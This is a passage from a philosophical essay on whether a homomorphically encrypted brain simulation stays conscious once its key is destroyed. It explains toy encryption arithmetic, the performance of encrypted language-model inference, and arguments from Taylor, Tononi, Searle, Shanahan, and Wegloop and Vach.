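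The same is true of a real key, except that the search takes too long. Van Dijk and colleagues describe an attack that guesses the noise in two published numbers, subtracts it, and takes the greatest common divisor of the results. The attack is certain to find the key eventually, and they expect no other number to fit. But if the noise in each number has 100 bits, there are about 2²⁰⁰ pairs of guesses to try, or more than 10⁶⁰. The published keys therefore still determine a "lost" key, but nobody can feasibly find it. The physical state of the computer generally determines what the encrypted brain is doing.

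We can infer much less from a single ciphertext. The number 712 is also 8 × 89, so it would decrypt to 0 under the key 89, and one can construct longer ciphertexts with two meaningful readings. In the example, the other two numbers rule out 89, because dividing them by 89 would leave remainders of 67 and 39.

With a one-time pad, by contrast, the ciphertext contains no information about what the message says. The sender adds a random bit from the pad to each bit of the message, ignoring the carry, and uses each pad bit only once. A 1 in the ciphertext could come from a message bit of 1 and a pad bit of 0, or from a message bit of 0 and a pad bit of 1. Someone who tried every possible pad would get every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which one was right. A computer can't run a brain simulation on data encrypted this way, though, because it can add the hidden bits but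 can't multiply them without the pad.

Secret sharing applies the same idea to several machines. To split a message bit between two computers, you give one a random bit and the other the sum of the two bits, again ignoring the carry. Neither share alone reveals anything about the message, but the two together determine it. The computers can run a program on shared data, as long as they communicate during multiplications. If one of them then destroys its shares, the other is left with only random bits. Someone who thinks a mind ends when the information about its states is gone could say that destroying the shares ends the mind, but not that melting the key does.

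Nobody has proved that finding a lost key must be hard. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, without the hint, anyone who could guess their scheme's encrypted bits noticeably better than chance could also find a hidden number from a list of its near-multiples, which they assume is hard. Publishing the hint requires a second assumption, that it is hard to pick out the few numbers in a long list that add up to a given total. Encrypting a key under itself requires a further assumption, called circular security. Cryptographers know of no attack on most schemes that do this, but they find it difficult to prove that none exists.

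Most schemes in use today replace the secret number with a secret list of numbers. According to the explainer *Exploring Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, their security depends on how hard it is to solve many equations that are all slightly wrong, a problem known as learning with errors. Nobody has proved that this problem is hard either, so a mathematical discovery could one day make the woman's key easy to find without changing anything in the computer that runs her.

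### What someone without the key can do

A stranger who came across the woman's computer could still switch it off, copy the ciphertexts to a second machine, or restart the simulation from an earlier copy. If he knew from the program where a certain bit was stored, he could also flip it without finding out what it had been. For example, adding 1 to 712 gives 713, which leaves a remainder of 6 and decrypts to 0.

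The stranger could speak to her as well. The owner of a key can publish a list of encryptions of 0, and anyone can then encrypt a bit by adding some of these together and adding the bit. For the key 101, the list might contain 206 and 408, which both leave a remainder of 4. Their sum plus 1 is 615, which leaves a remainder of 9 and so encrypts 1. The stranger could encrypt a recording of his voice this way and pass it to the program as sound. He would know what he had said, but her answer would come out as ciphertext, which he could never read.

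He could even apply a rule that depended on her hidden state. Suppose a bit s becomes 1 when she asks for the simulation to stop. He couldn't make the computer halt when s is 1, because halting would reveal s. But he could change the program so that at every step it replaced her state with

s × (present state) + (1 − s) × (next state)

If she asked to stop, her simulated brain would freeze, but the computer would keep doing the same amount of work, so he would never know whether she had stopped. In the same way, he could add a rule that relieved any pain above a certain level, if he understood the program well enough to tell which data stood for pain.

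Someone without the key could still learn what the encrypted simulation contained if they had kept an unencrypted copy of the woman's scan and a record of everything that went into the simulation. They could then run it again without encryption, although this would not work if the original used hidden random numbers. To prevent this, the technicians would have to delete the scan as well as melt the memory stick.

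Fully homomorphic encryption keeps data confidential, but it doesn't by itself let anyone verify that the computer ran the right program. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) make this point in their paper on *Cerium*, a system for running neural networks on encrypted data.

### How far this is from a brain

The early schemes were too slow to be practical. With the settings that van Dijk and colleagues suggest, the ciphertext for one bit has roughly λ⁵ bits, where λ measures the level of security. If λ is 100, the ciphertext takes up more than a gigabyte. Gentry and Shai Halevi built the first complete working system, using lattices, and American Scientist reported that each refresh took 30 minutes.

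Current systems pack thousands of numbers into each ciphertext and tolerate small errors in the results. The largest neural network run this way appears to be Llama-3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections). Jayashankar and colleagues ran it on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in 43 seconds on eight graphics processors. On a single processor it took 241 seconds, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds it takes without encryption. The run included 5,890 refreshes, and the model's parameters would have filled 112 terabytes if the system hadn't compressed them.

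*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time for a similar prompt to 21.6 seconds on eight processors of another type, and cites a rival system with a reported time of 20 seconds. Progress has been fast. *TurboFHE* ran BERT-Base, a much smaller language model, in 24.6 seconds on one processor, while a system published in 2025 took 602 seconds on the same type of processor.

These times for Llama-3-8B cover only the processing of the prompt. To write a longer text, a model has to take in each token it produces before choosing the next, which is more like a simulated brain running by itself. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) presents a system that runs this whole loop under encryption, so the owner of the key can stay offline until the text is finished. The paper describes it as the first to do so on a server with graphics processors.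 With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, each new token took 544 seconds. The system has to approximate any function that isn't made of additions and multiplications, and the paper reports that at some steps the encrypted model chose a different token from the unencrypted one.

A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections, over 10,000 times the number of parameters in Llama-3-8B, and a living connection is more complicated than a parameter. But suppose a computer could run the plain simulation of the woman in real time, and encryption made it 12,000 times slower. Four hours by the sea would then take about five and a half years. The delay could well be longer, because the Llama figures come from systems that encrypt only the text and leave the model's parameters readable. If the technicians also encrypted the woman's connections, the computer would have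 to multiply encrypted numbers by each other far more often, which takes more computation than multiplying them by readable ones.

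## The simulation whose key is destroyed

Nobody could ever find out whether the woman in the encrypted simulation experiences her afternoon by the sea. Jessica Taylor still argues, in the October 2025 essay *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, that anyone who accepts that simulations can be conscious should probably accept that this one can be too. Taylor starts from an ordinary simulation and changes it in small steps until the key is gone. The argument mainly concerns what a simulated person believes, such as that there is a wall behind her, and sets aside questions such as whether red looks the same to her as to us.

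### From an ordinary simulation to a lost key

Taylor assumes that each physical state of the world comes with exactly one mental state, and that a digital computer simulating a brain can be conscious. She gives three reasons for the second assumption. If no computer could reproduce a mind's behaviour, physics would have to include processes that no computer can calculate, which she finds dubious. She also relies on the argument that, if computers couldn't be conscious, replacing neurons one at a time with digital parts would make consciousness fade or vanish unnoticed. Finally, anyone who knew that computers can't be conscious would also know that we aren't living in a computer simulation, which is a strong conclusion to draw from philosophy alone.

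The next step encrypts the simulation but leaves the key beside the computer, so the encryption hides nothing in practice. Taylor compares it to software that lets one computer imitate another, which few people who believe in digital minds would expect to remove a mind. Her main reason is that you can't get something from nothing. Suppose a company employs simulated people and encrypts them, hoping to get their work without anyone experiencing it. When it decrypts the results, it has everything the plain simulation would have produced, including any essays the workers wrote about consciousness and perhaps a record of every brain state. Taylor doubts that encryption could remove the experience and leave all this in place.

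The principle needs care, because a pocket calculator gets the same sum as a person who adds consciously. But the calculator doesn't go through the person's brain states, while the encrypted run goes through an encrypted version of each one. Someone who accepts digital minds but rejects this step therefore has to explain what is wrong with the encrypted versions. Taylor calls this position "picky quasi-functionalism". The best case for it is that the encrypted machine performs the same operations whatever the woman is doing, so a functionalist who thinks consciousness depends on the pattern of causes could deny that the machine has the brain's pattern.

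Taylor then moves the key further away, one centimetre at a time, until it is a light-year from the computer. Anyone who thinks the distance matters must say that the woman's experience either ends at one particular centimetre or fades as the key recedes, although nothing in the computer changes. The company could also let the run finish while the key was far away, then fetch the key to read the results. If the run had not been conscious, the company would again be getting something from nothing.

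An objector can avoid naming the exact distance at which moving the key makes a difference by saying that the mind depends on decryption, not on where the key is. Resch considered this in his mailing-list post *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, where he suggested that the encrypted brain might be a "philosophical zombie", which functions like a conscious person but experiences nothing, until someone decrypts it. But decrypting the final state of a year-long run takes little computation and doesn't retrace the year, so the year's experiences, if there were any, occurred during the encrypted run and not during the decryption.

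In the last step, somebody destroys the distant key. Taylor appeals to locality, the principle that what happens in one place doesn't depend directly on what happens far away. If destroying the key changed the woman's behaviour, the effect would have travelled faster than light. If it ended her experience and left her behaviour the same, she would have become a zombie because of an event she had no way of noticing. Taylor adds that somebody might later guess the key. It would be strange if the woman's consciousness stopped when the key was destroyed and resumed after a lucky guess.

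The best objection to this step is that being conscious is a relation to other things, like being a widow. A woman whose husband dies a light-year away becomes a widow without receiving any signal, and her behaviour doesn't change until she hears the news. Physics therefore doesn't rule out the kind of dependence that Taylor rejects, but relativity makes it awkward for experience. Observers moving at different speeds could disagree by almost two years about which moment at the computer is simultaneous with an event a light-year away, and none of them would be uniquely right. This doesn't matter for widowhood, but if a pain depended on such a distant event, there would be no fact about whether it stopped this year or next.

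In the opening scenario, the technicians melt the key before the simulation starts, so the argument also needs locality in time. Taylor holds that a mind can depend on the distant past only through traces that the past has left in the present. She points out that somebody could in principle fill the computer's memory at random and happen to produce a valid encrypted brain. This is extremely unlikely, but such a machine would run exactly as the woman's does, and no key for it would ever have existed.

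### Whether the hidden states belong to the machine

A functionalist therefore has most reason to question the encryption itself. The machine has to pass the counterfactual test, and Kanai and Ma also require that its states be its own and not an observer's invention. Among other things, the group a physical state belongs to, together with the input, must determine which group comes next, and interfering with the system must change the later groups in a regular way.

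They illustrate their conditions with a tiny machine that has two bits, x and y, and receives an input bit, u. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes the exclusive-or of the old x and u. You can run this machine under the whole-number encryption with the key 101, using 306 to encrypt u = 1. The computer gets the ciphertext for the new y by adding the ciphertexts for the old x and u.

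| Ciphertext for x | Sum with 306 | Remainder on dividing by 101 | New y | Should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 712 (x = 1) | 1,018 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 512 (also x = 1) | 818 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 713 (x changed to 0) | 1,019 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows start from different numbers that encrypt the same bit, and they lead to the same hidden result. In the third row, someone has interfered by adding 1 to 712, and the hidden result changes as the program requires. The groups "encrypts 0" and "encrypts 1" therefore meet both conditions, as long as the noise stays small. A wrong key doesn't give groups like these. With the key 89, both 512 and 306 in the second row stand for 1, so their sum should stand for 0, but it leaves a remainder of 17 and stands for 1. The machine's arithmetic fits the reading with 101 but not the one with 89, whether or not anyone has a copy of the key.

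A picky functionalist can still point to another of Kanai and Ma's requirements, that the distinctions must make a difference to how the system behaves. In the encrypted machine, changing a hidden 0 to a hidden 1 changes other hidden bits but nothing that a simple measurement could detect. The defender can reply that the hidden bits determine later hidden bits, which is all that bits do in a program. To exclude them, the functionalist would have to add that a distinction counts only if some simple process can detect it, which would make the mind depend on whether its states can be found.

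### A decoder that exists but that nobody can find

The decoding test raises the same issue. If the technicians built the key into the computer and attached a screen, a short, fast program could show what the woman sees, and the simulation would pass the test. If they then removed the screen and the key, the program would still exist in the way an unknown prime number exists. Some string of digits would decrypt everything, but nobody could find it.

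Aaronson's test calls for a translator that couldn't do the computation alone. The woman's simulation passes without the key if such a translator only has to exist, but fails if somebody has to be able to produce it. Computer scientists use both standards. Sometimes they require a method for constructing a program. Other times they allow the program an "advice" string without asking how anyone could obtain it, and the lost key would be such a string.

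The purpose of the test favours requiring only that a decoder exist. Aaronson wanted to exclude translators that do the computing themselves, and the woman's decoder doesn't do her thinking, whether or not anyone has it. The decoder's shortness also answers a commenter's objection to Taylor that if minds can be encrypted, any string of digits seems to encode every possible mind, given the right encoding. That is true if the decoder can be as long as you like, which is how Putnam's table gives a mind to a rock. But there are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ keys of 1,000 bits. If you tried all of them on a million random bits, the chance that any would produce a particular million-bit record of brain activity would be about 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰. So if a short key turns a long run into an orderly life, the order must have been in the run. Dennett similarly proposed in 1991 that a pattern in data is real if the data has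 a description shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

Someone who prefers findability can say that we attribute minds in order to explain things, and that a pattern no possible observer could use explains nothing. But it is hard to say who has to be able to find the decoder. If it is people with today's methods, a mathematician who broke the encryption next year would make it true that the woman had been conscious this year. If it is any computer that physics allows, human ignorance no longer matters, but there is no natural cutoff for how difficult the search can be. A schoolchild can find the key 101, a laptop can find a somewhat longer one, and each added digit lengthens the search. The woman's consciousness would have to fade as the technicians chose longer keys, while the decrypted record of her afternoon stayed the same. Many people came to accept conscious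 simulations because they found this kind of unnoticed fading implausible.

Some computations are also harder to find than others in systems that nobody has encrypted. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect two features of its input, one simple and one complicated, and it learned to detect both without error. Yet in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over half of the variation in activity, and the complicated one for only about 5 percent. Some networks trained on the same complicated tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier tasks. A scientist who compared patterns of activity could therefore overlook a computation that the network performs reliably, or conclude that two networks doing the same thing were doing different things.

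Lampinen and colleagues treat homomorphic encryption as the extreme case. Their working definition of a representation has two parts: people can reliably decode the activity, and changing it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. A hidden bit in the woman's simulation fully meets the second condition within the encrypted program, but it meets the first only for someone who has the key. The woman's computer would fail a test for consciousness based on finding activity that resembles a brain's, whether or not a copy of the key existed. That failure would reflect a limit of the test and would not be evidence about whether she is conscious.

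### What the woman knows and an observer cannot work out

Taylor thinks that if the encrypted woman is conscious, she can know something that an observer who knows the complete physical state of the world at this moment can't work out. The observer has the most powerful computer that physics allows, presumably a quantum computer, but can only carry out efficient calculations, which means that the number of steps must not grow too quickly as the problem gets larger. If the encryption is secure, the observer can't work out whether the woman is looking at a gull or a boat.

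She may know harder things too. Before encrypting the simulation, the technicians could have put a slip of paper in her coat pocket giving the solution to a mathematical problem nobody else can solve, or even her own key. Taylor says that mind then "exceeds physics" as far as knowledge is concerned. An observer who also knew the whole past could find out how the technicians chose the key. Taylor appeals to locality in time, replying that the woman's beliefs depend on her present state, so the observer shouldn't need the past to know them.

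Taylor distinguishes physics from reality as a whole, which may include more than physics. This would be the case, for example, if our universe were a simulation running on something else. She asks whether someone with complete knowledge of reality could efficiently work out what the woman experiences. This question has three possible answers.

| Path | What it would take to work out the woman's experience efficiently | Main difficulty |
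|---|---|---|
| Mind exceeds reality | Nothing is enough, not even all the information and computing power in reality | Her experience is real, but nothing real yields it efficiently |
| Reality exceeds physics in computing power | A deeper level that can break codes no quantum computer can break | It is unclear why we live in a world with less computing power |
| Reality exceeds physics in information | Facts about large-scale patterns, in addition to the microscopic facts | Reality contains facts that a microscopic description leaves out |

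The second path has a precedent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can be arranged into a working computer. If creatures in this grid encrypted their messages with RSA, no computer in their world could efficiently read them without the key, but someone in ours with a large quantum computer could. Similarly, a world deeper than ours might efficiently compute things that ours cannot. On the third path, reality might directly contain the fact that a woman sees a gull, as well as the facts about each electron in the computer. Taylor loosely compares this to HashLife, a program that runs the Game of Life faster by storing large recurring patterns.

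Taylor finds the first path the least intuitive and thinks the second has the fewest conceptual problems. The second and third both imply that strict physicalism, the view that physical facts are all there is, is false. She accepts that one of these two is probably right, but admits she doesn't know what to think.

### Facts that are fixed but hard to compute

The obvious reply is that physics can determine a fact without making it easy to work out. The number 10,403 has exactly two prime factors, 101 and 103. A thousand-digit number also determines its prime factors, even if nobody with an ordinary computer could find them, and nobody concludes from this that the factors are something beyond the number. In the same way, the computer's physical state can determine what the woman sees, although no observer could work it out.

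Taylor is uncomfortable with her first path because it seems to require an extra computation, a search through all the keys to discover the hidden pattern on which experience depends. Nothing in reality has time for this search, but the woman doesn't need it to know what she is seeing. Someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the result without having factored anything. Similarly, the woman knows that she is looking at a gull because the computer simulated the light reaching her eyes and her brain's response to it. Each of these steps is easy, and the computer carries them out on encrypted data. Only working backward from the ciphertexts is hard.

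This also answers Resch's question of how an encrypted mind could access its own states without the key. When the woman notices that she is cold, one part of the encrypted program uses the output of another, and both work with ciphertexts. She doesn't need the key for this, just as you don't need a wiring diagram of your brain to notice that you are cold.

Part of Taylor's worry remains. As far as anyone knows, a quantum computer could efficiently simulate the known laws of physics. A law linking physical states to experiences would be an exception if it linked the woman's ciphertexts to the sight of a gull. Someone who expects every law of nature to be efficiently computable therefore has a reason to look for more information or more computing power. For anyone else, the first path is only a claim about how hard some facts are to discover, which is compatible with physicalism.

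In a comment on Taylor's essay, J Bostock found the first path the most intuitive, and saw no reason why something that knew the physical state of his brain should be able to work out its contents efficiently. He also suggested that decoding might be easier than it looks. Encryption only translates one set of states into another, so an observer who can build a causal model of the plain brain might be able to build one of the encrypted brain. This is partly right, because the program is normally visible, but the observer would still not know the hidden values. Another commenter added that a scientist studying an ordinary brain can watch its inputs and outputs and notice when it returns to an earlier state, but that under encryption all of this looks like random bits.

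A commenter also objected by comparing the woman's experience to a rainbow. The commenter argued that the state of the air and the light determines how a rainbow looks to someone, even if no observer could efficiently calculate this, and we don't say that rainbows exceed physics. Taylor replied that nobody has shown this calculation to be hard in the way that breaking a code is. She is right about rainbows, but the same objection can be made using the factors of a large number.

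Adele Lopez, also commenting on the essay, thought consciousness was irrelevant. A simulated robot with a few sensors and basic logic also "knows" facts about its surroundings, such as whether a door is open. If the simulation is encrypted, an outside observer can't work out what the robot has registered. Few people would give up physicalism because of an encrypted robot, so any special difficulty in the woman's case must come from her having experiences, not from the encryption.

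Another commenter described an observer who could use the published encryptions of 0 to encrypt a copy of herself and run it alongside the woman under the same key. The copy could examine the woman's brain in detail, but could never send a readable report to the outside. If encrypted minds are conscious, the copy would know what the woman sees, and would have learned it by ordinary physical means. The claim that no physically possible observer could efficiently learn the woman's state is therefore too strong.

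### Judging the hardware

Taylor's argument assumes that the plain simulation is conscious, so it can't persuade people who deny this. The most detailed theory that implies the plain simulation isn't conscious is integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. It derives the physical requirements for consciousness from features that every experience is supposed to have. One such feature is unity. When you see the word "honeymoon", you have a single experience of the word, not separate experiences of "honey" and "moon". According to the theory, the parts of a conscious system must therefore affect one another so thoroughly that dividing the system would destroy something.

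It measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi). To calculate Φ, a researcher works out how a system's present state limits its possible past and future states, divides the system where the division affects those limits least, and measures how much is lost. A system is conscious if its Φ is higher than that of any overlapping system. Two people in conversation influence each other far less than the neurons within each brain influence one another, so there are two minds, and they don't together form a third.

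Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, applied the theory to brain simulations. They note that mass bends space-time, but a computer simulating a giant star doesn't bend the space-time around it. They think consciousness is also a real causal property, which a simulated brain has only in the simulation. The computer is as real as a brain, but whether it is conscious depends on its transistors, not the neurons it simulates. Each transistor interacts directly with only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would divide into many tiny systems with very low Φ and experience "next to nothing".

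The theory has since been revised but keeps this conclusion. *Integrated information theory* (2026), a review, says that the current version, IIT 4.0, starts from six properties of experience, one more than Tononi and Koch listed. It also says that the theory's mathematical procedure is a tool for researchers and doesn't imply that consciousness is an algorithm. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analyzed pairs of small systems in which a basic computer perfectly simulates the other system. They found that, under the theory, the two can differ in experience regardless of what the simulated system does. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that the software makes no difference to whether a system is conscious, but that a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical causes were arranged much as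 they are in a natural brain.

On this theory, the key is irrelevant. The plain and encrypted simulations run on similar hardware, and neither contains a woman who sees the sea. A supporter of the theory could still accept Taylor's later steps, because the theory treats consciousness as intrinsic to a system and independent of outside observers. If a machine had the right physical structure and worked on encrypted data, destroying a distant key would not affect its consciousness.

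This conclusion depends on treating transistors as the units. Kanai and Ma object that a system's units might instead be combinations of hardware elements, and that a simulation might have experience at this coarser level even if there is more integration at a finer one. The theory rules that out only because it assumes that a system can be conscious at just one level. Their proposal would strengthen the case for consciousness in the plain simulation, where such a unit could be a simulated neuron. In the encrypted simulation, the matching unit would be something like "whether this number leaves an odd remainder when divided by the key". Relaxing the theory in this way therefore requires deciding whether such units are too contrived to count, which is the same question that arises in the dispute about decoders.

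### Twin Tononi

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, imagines tiny robots gradually replacing the neurons of Tononi, the inventor of integrated information theory. The robots pass their signals to an outside computer that simulates the neurons and the connections between them. Tononi doesn't know about this, and his behaviour never changes. In the end, his whole brain is a digital simulation, which Shanahan calls Twin Tononi. Twin Tononi still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious.

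Somebody then shows Twin Tononi a scan of his head. He can refuse to believe it, concede that he isn't conscious, or give up his view that simulations can't be conscious. Shanahan expects him to give up that view, because the original Tononi regards his own consciousness as the one thing he can be certain of, and Twin Tononi has the same dispositions. The original Tononi would have to say his twin is mistaken about his own experience. Yet functionally the same sequence of causes leads both men to say they are conscious, and their level of Φ plays no part in it. Shanahan can't see why one would be more entitled to the claim than the other.

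Shanahan also imagines offering the real Tononi $10,000 to be tortured while a simulation temporarily replaces his brain. The experimenters promise to erase the memory before they switch his neurons back on. The theory implies that he should accept, because nobody would feel the torture, but Shanahan bets that not even its most committed supporter would.

The story doesn't refute the theory. Its defenders can say that Twin Tononi's statements are what they would expect from a perfect unconscious copy, and that fear of the wager is a habit rather than an argument. But they then have to admit that the real Tononi's statements aren't evidence of his high Φ either. Shanahan concedes that functionalists have the same problem, because people have no more access to the functional organization of their brains than to their Φ. He proposes that "I am conscious" doesn't report a discovery that could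 be wrong, and compares it to the "Ta da!" a magician shouts when stepping out of a box.

The story is persuasive because we can understand Twin Tononi's protests. If he were encrypted, he would protest just as much, but his protests would come out as ciphertext. Shanahan thinks we should decide whether an artificial being is conscious by examining it and, preferably, interacting with it. Nobody can converse with the woman whose key is gone, so his method gives no reason to affirm or deny that she is conscious.

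### Searle's room with encrypted symbols

Searle's objection to simulated minds doesn't depend on measuring anything. In his best-known thought experiment, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for rearranging the characters. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them, and Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding. Searle also considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which the man runs by opening and closing valves in water pipes laid out like the brain's connections. Searle thought there was still no understanding, because the pipes reproduce the pattern of firing without the brain's power to cause mental states.

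If the symbols in Searle's Chinese room were encrypted and the key destroyed, nobody could read them, whereas a Chinese speaker looking over the man's shoulder could have read the original characters. This doesn't strengthen Searle's argument, since the man already understood none of the symbols. It doesn't weaken the usual reply either, which is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and symbols, because that reply doesn't depend on anyone in the room being able to read them.

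Searle's supporters often add that simulated water doesn't make anything wet. Kanai and Ma answer that simulated water can still dissolve simulated salt and keep a simulated swimmer afloat, so the question is which causes and effects matter. Moreover, a simulated calculation is a real calculation, so if thinking resembles calculating more than getting wet, a simulated thinker really thinks. In the encrypted example, the computer found the exclusive-or of 1 and 1 when it added 712 and 512, and it seems odd to say that this would stop being true if everyone forgot the key, 101.

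Others say more about which biological powers are missing. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, discusses the view that consciousness depends on being alive. Kanai and Ma list features that might be necessary on this view: metabolism, cell membranes, chemical transmitters and the way an organism maintains itself. If any of these is necessary, the woman has no experience with or without the key. But Kanai and Ma insist that anyone who holds this view say what the feature contributes to consciousness, because otherwise it is unclear why something else couldn't contribute the same thing.

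### States that nobody can interpret

Some people accept that an unencrypted simulation could be conscious but think losing the key matters. In the discussion of the LessWrong link post about Aaronson's talk, one commenter tied consciousness to language. The commenter argued that language exists to communicate meaning, and that symbols that can't mean anything to anyone communicate nothing, so an encrypted simulation without a key isn't conscious. Unlike Searle's view or integrated information theory, this argument gives the key a role, because the key connects the symbols to possible readers.

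But someone who can't communicate can still have experiences. Tononi and Koch point out that a person who lies asleep, silent and motionless, may be having a vivid dream. She can describe it if you wake her, but she would have had it even if nobody had. They also mention patients who can't move or speak but whose brain activity changes in the right way when a doctor gives them an instruction. Doctors couldn't have detected this before there were brain scanners, but such patients were presumably conscious then too.

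A defender can reply that some possible observer could reach a dreamer or a patient, but not the woman. But the woman interprets things herself. When she reads a sign on the beach that warns of strong currents, she stays out of the simulated water, just as she would if the technicians had never encrypted anything. If her states still need an interpreter outside the simulation to have meaning, it is hard to see why the interpreter's own brain states don't need one too.

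## One encrypted run that decrypts to two lives

If a short key turns a long encrypted run into an orderly life, the order was almost certainly in the run already. But two short keys can turn the same run into two different lives. In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, Wegloop and Vach (2020) argue from this that no computer program, encrypted or not, can reproduce a particular person's experiences.

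### Two messages in one list of numbers

Wegloop and Vach use the whole-number scheme with a prime number as the key and no noise, so dividing an encrypted number by the key leaves the hidden bit as the remainder. This makes the scheme easy to break, but the argument depends only on the arithmetic, which still works.

With the keys 3 and 5, four numbers cover every combination of two bits.

| Number | Bit under key 3 | Bit under key 5 |
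|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

The list 15, 6, 10, 16 therefore decrypts to 0011 under key 3 and 0101 under key 5. One list can encode any two messages of the same length, and any two different primes work as keys. Where the two messages differ, the number must be a multiple of one prime and 1 more than a multiple of the other. For example, 6 is 2 × 3 and also 5 + 1, while 10 is 2 × 5 and also 9 + 1. Euclid's algorithm finds such numbers quickly even for very large primes.

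A computer can now calculate with the list without knowing either key. To get AND, it multiplies two numbers, x and y. For OR, which gives 1 if at least one bit is 1, it computes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). For NOT, it subtracts x from 1.

| Operation | Calculation | Under key 3 | Under key 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 AND 16 | 10 × 16 = 160 | 1 AND 1 = 1 | 0 AND 1 = 0 |
| 15 OR 6 | 1 − (−14)(−5) = −69 | 0 OR 0 = 0 | 0 OR 1 = 1 |
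| NOT 6 | 1 − 6 = −5 | NOT 0 = 1 | NOT 1 = 0 |

Dividing −69 by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, and dividing it by 5 leaves a remainder of 1, because −69 is 1 more than −70. Wegloop and Vach connect ten such operations into a circuit with nine inputs. The computer runs the circuit once and outputs −1,223,600,000, which decrypts to 1 under key 3 and 0 under key 5. Each answer is correct for the inputs that its key reveals.

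### From two messages to a contradiction

The argument replaces the small circuit with a simulated person. Someone sits in a room and watches a video while a camera and a microphone record their reaction. A program simulates the person so well that, for any video, it produces the same recording the person would. In one video, somebody asks "What is your name?", and in another, a cat plays with yarn. The person has a different experience each time.

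Wegloop and Vach then consider two assumptions, which they label with Greek letters:

- Ψ (psi): If a program gives the same output as a person for every input, running it produces the same experience that the person would have.
- Σ (sigma): The experience that a run produces depends only on the program and its input, and it doesn't matter how anyone produced that input.

If you encrypt the question video with the first key, run the program on it and decrypt the result with the same key, you get the person's answer. By Ψ, the procedure therefore produces the experience of being asked one's name. If you do the same to the cat video with the second key, the procedure produces the experience of watching a cat. But you can arrange for both videos to encrypt to the same list of numbers. The computer then does the same thing in both cases, so by Σ it produces the same experience. Being asked your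 name would have to feel just like watching a cat, so Wegloop and Vach conclude that Ψ is false. They assume that decrypting a result can't change what somebody experienced earlier.

Giving up Σ might save Ψ, because the same list could then produce one experience if it came from the question and another if it came from the cat. Wegloop and Vach reply that a random number generator could also have produced the list, and that nobody would know which history leads to the experience they want. Their reply shows only that nobody could be sure of simulating a chosen experience, which is a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. A better reason to keep Σ is that if the past can affect a mind only through traces in the present, two identical lists in identical computers must produce the same experience.

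The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because Wegloop and Vach allow that a simulation may have experiences, as long as they are generally unlike those of the person it imitates. They also allow that copying a person's physical processes might reproduce her experiences. They propose that experiences could belong to physical processes rather than to the computations people find in them.

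Computational functionalists don't have to accept Ψ, which depends only on behaviour and implies that a giant table of responses would be conscious. But if the program simulates the person's brain step by step, the encrypted run contains the right steps for both videos, so functionalists who reject Ψ still have to say what the run's experience is like.

### Two computations side by side

The functionalist can answer that the run produces two experiences and nobody has both. Wegloop and Vach consider runs with several experiences, but Ψ requires the whole result to match what one person would feel. Functionalism requires only that the right computation be enough for an experience, whatever else the same machine is doing. If a computer simulated you in one half of its memory and your neighbour in the other, nobody would infer that you and your neighbour feel the same.

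In the encrypted run, both computations use the same memory, but the arithmetic keeps them apart. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number's remainders on division by 3 and by 5 can form any pair, and together they fix its remainder on division by 15. Each number on the list can therefore hold two independent bits, one under each key. Adding or multiplying two numbers combines their bits under key 3 separately from their bits under key 5.

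An engineer can confirm this by interfering with the run. If she adds 6 to the 10 in the AND operation, the computer multiplies 16 by 16 and gets 256, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either key. This changes the result under key 5 from 0 to 1 but leaves the result under key 3 at 1. She could alter one life throughout the run without disturbing the other. Both computations therefore pass the counterfactual test. They also pass Chalmers's test, which requires the parts of a computation to occupy separate regions, because no two bits of the same life share a memory location.

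Chalmers suggests ascribing mental properties to a physical system paired with one of the computations it carries out. This removes the contradiction, because the computer paired with the first computation is being asked its name, while the same computer paired with the second is watching a cat. He treats Searle's Chinese room similarly. The man's brain carries out one computation and the marks on paper carry out another, so it is no surprise if the man doesn't understand what the second mind understands.

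The best support for this answer comes from a remark by Wegloop and Vach themselves. If the program includes the simulated brain state in each output and uses it as part of the next input, the simulated person can hold a conversation. Two callers with different keys could then have two video calls at once, and the program would run no more often than for one call. Each caller would get sensible answers and notice no sign of the other, so it would be arbitrary to call one conversation real and the other an artifact of decoding.

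The second call requires numbers long enough to hold both bits. A memory location with k binary digits can't hold more than k independent bits, so a computer of a given size can hold only a limited number of unrelated lives. Putnam's rock has no such limit, because all the information about each life is in the table someone writes to interpret the rock.

Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* gives an electronic version of the same idea. He describes a gate with three ranges of voltage: below 2.5 volts, between 2.5 and 5, and above 5. The gate computes AND whether you count only voltages above 5 as a 1 or everything above 2.5. When both inputs are at 3 volts, the output is about 3 volts, so the gate is computing "0 AND 0 is 0" on the first reading and "1 AND 1 is 1" on the second. Shagrir thinks a machine made from such gates could have one mind that sees a red ball and another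 that sees a blue one, though he admits he has no proof.

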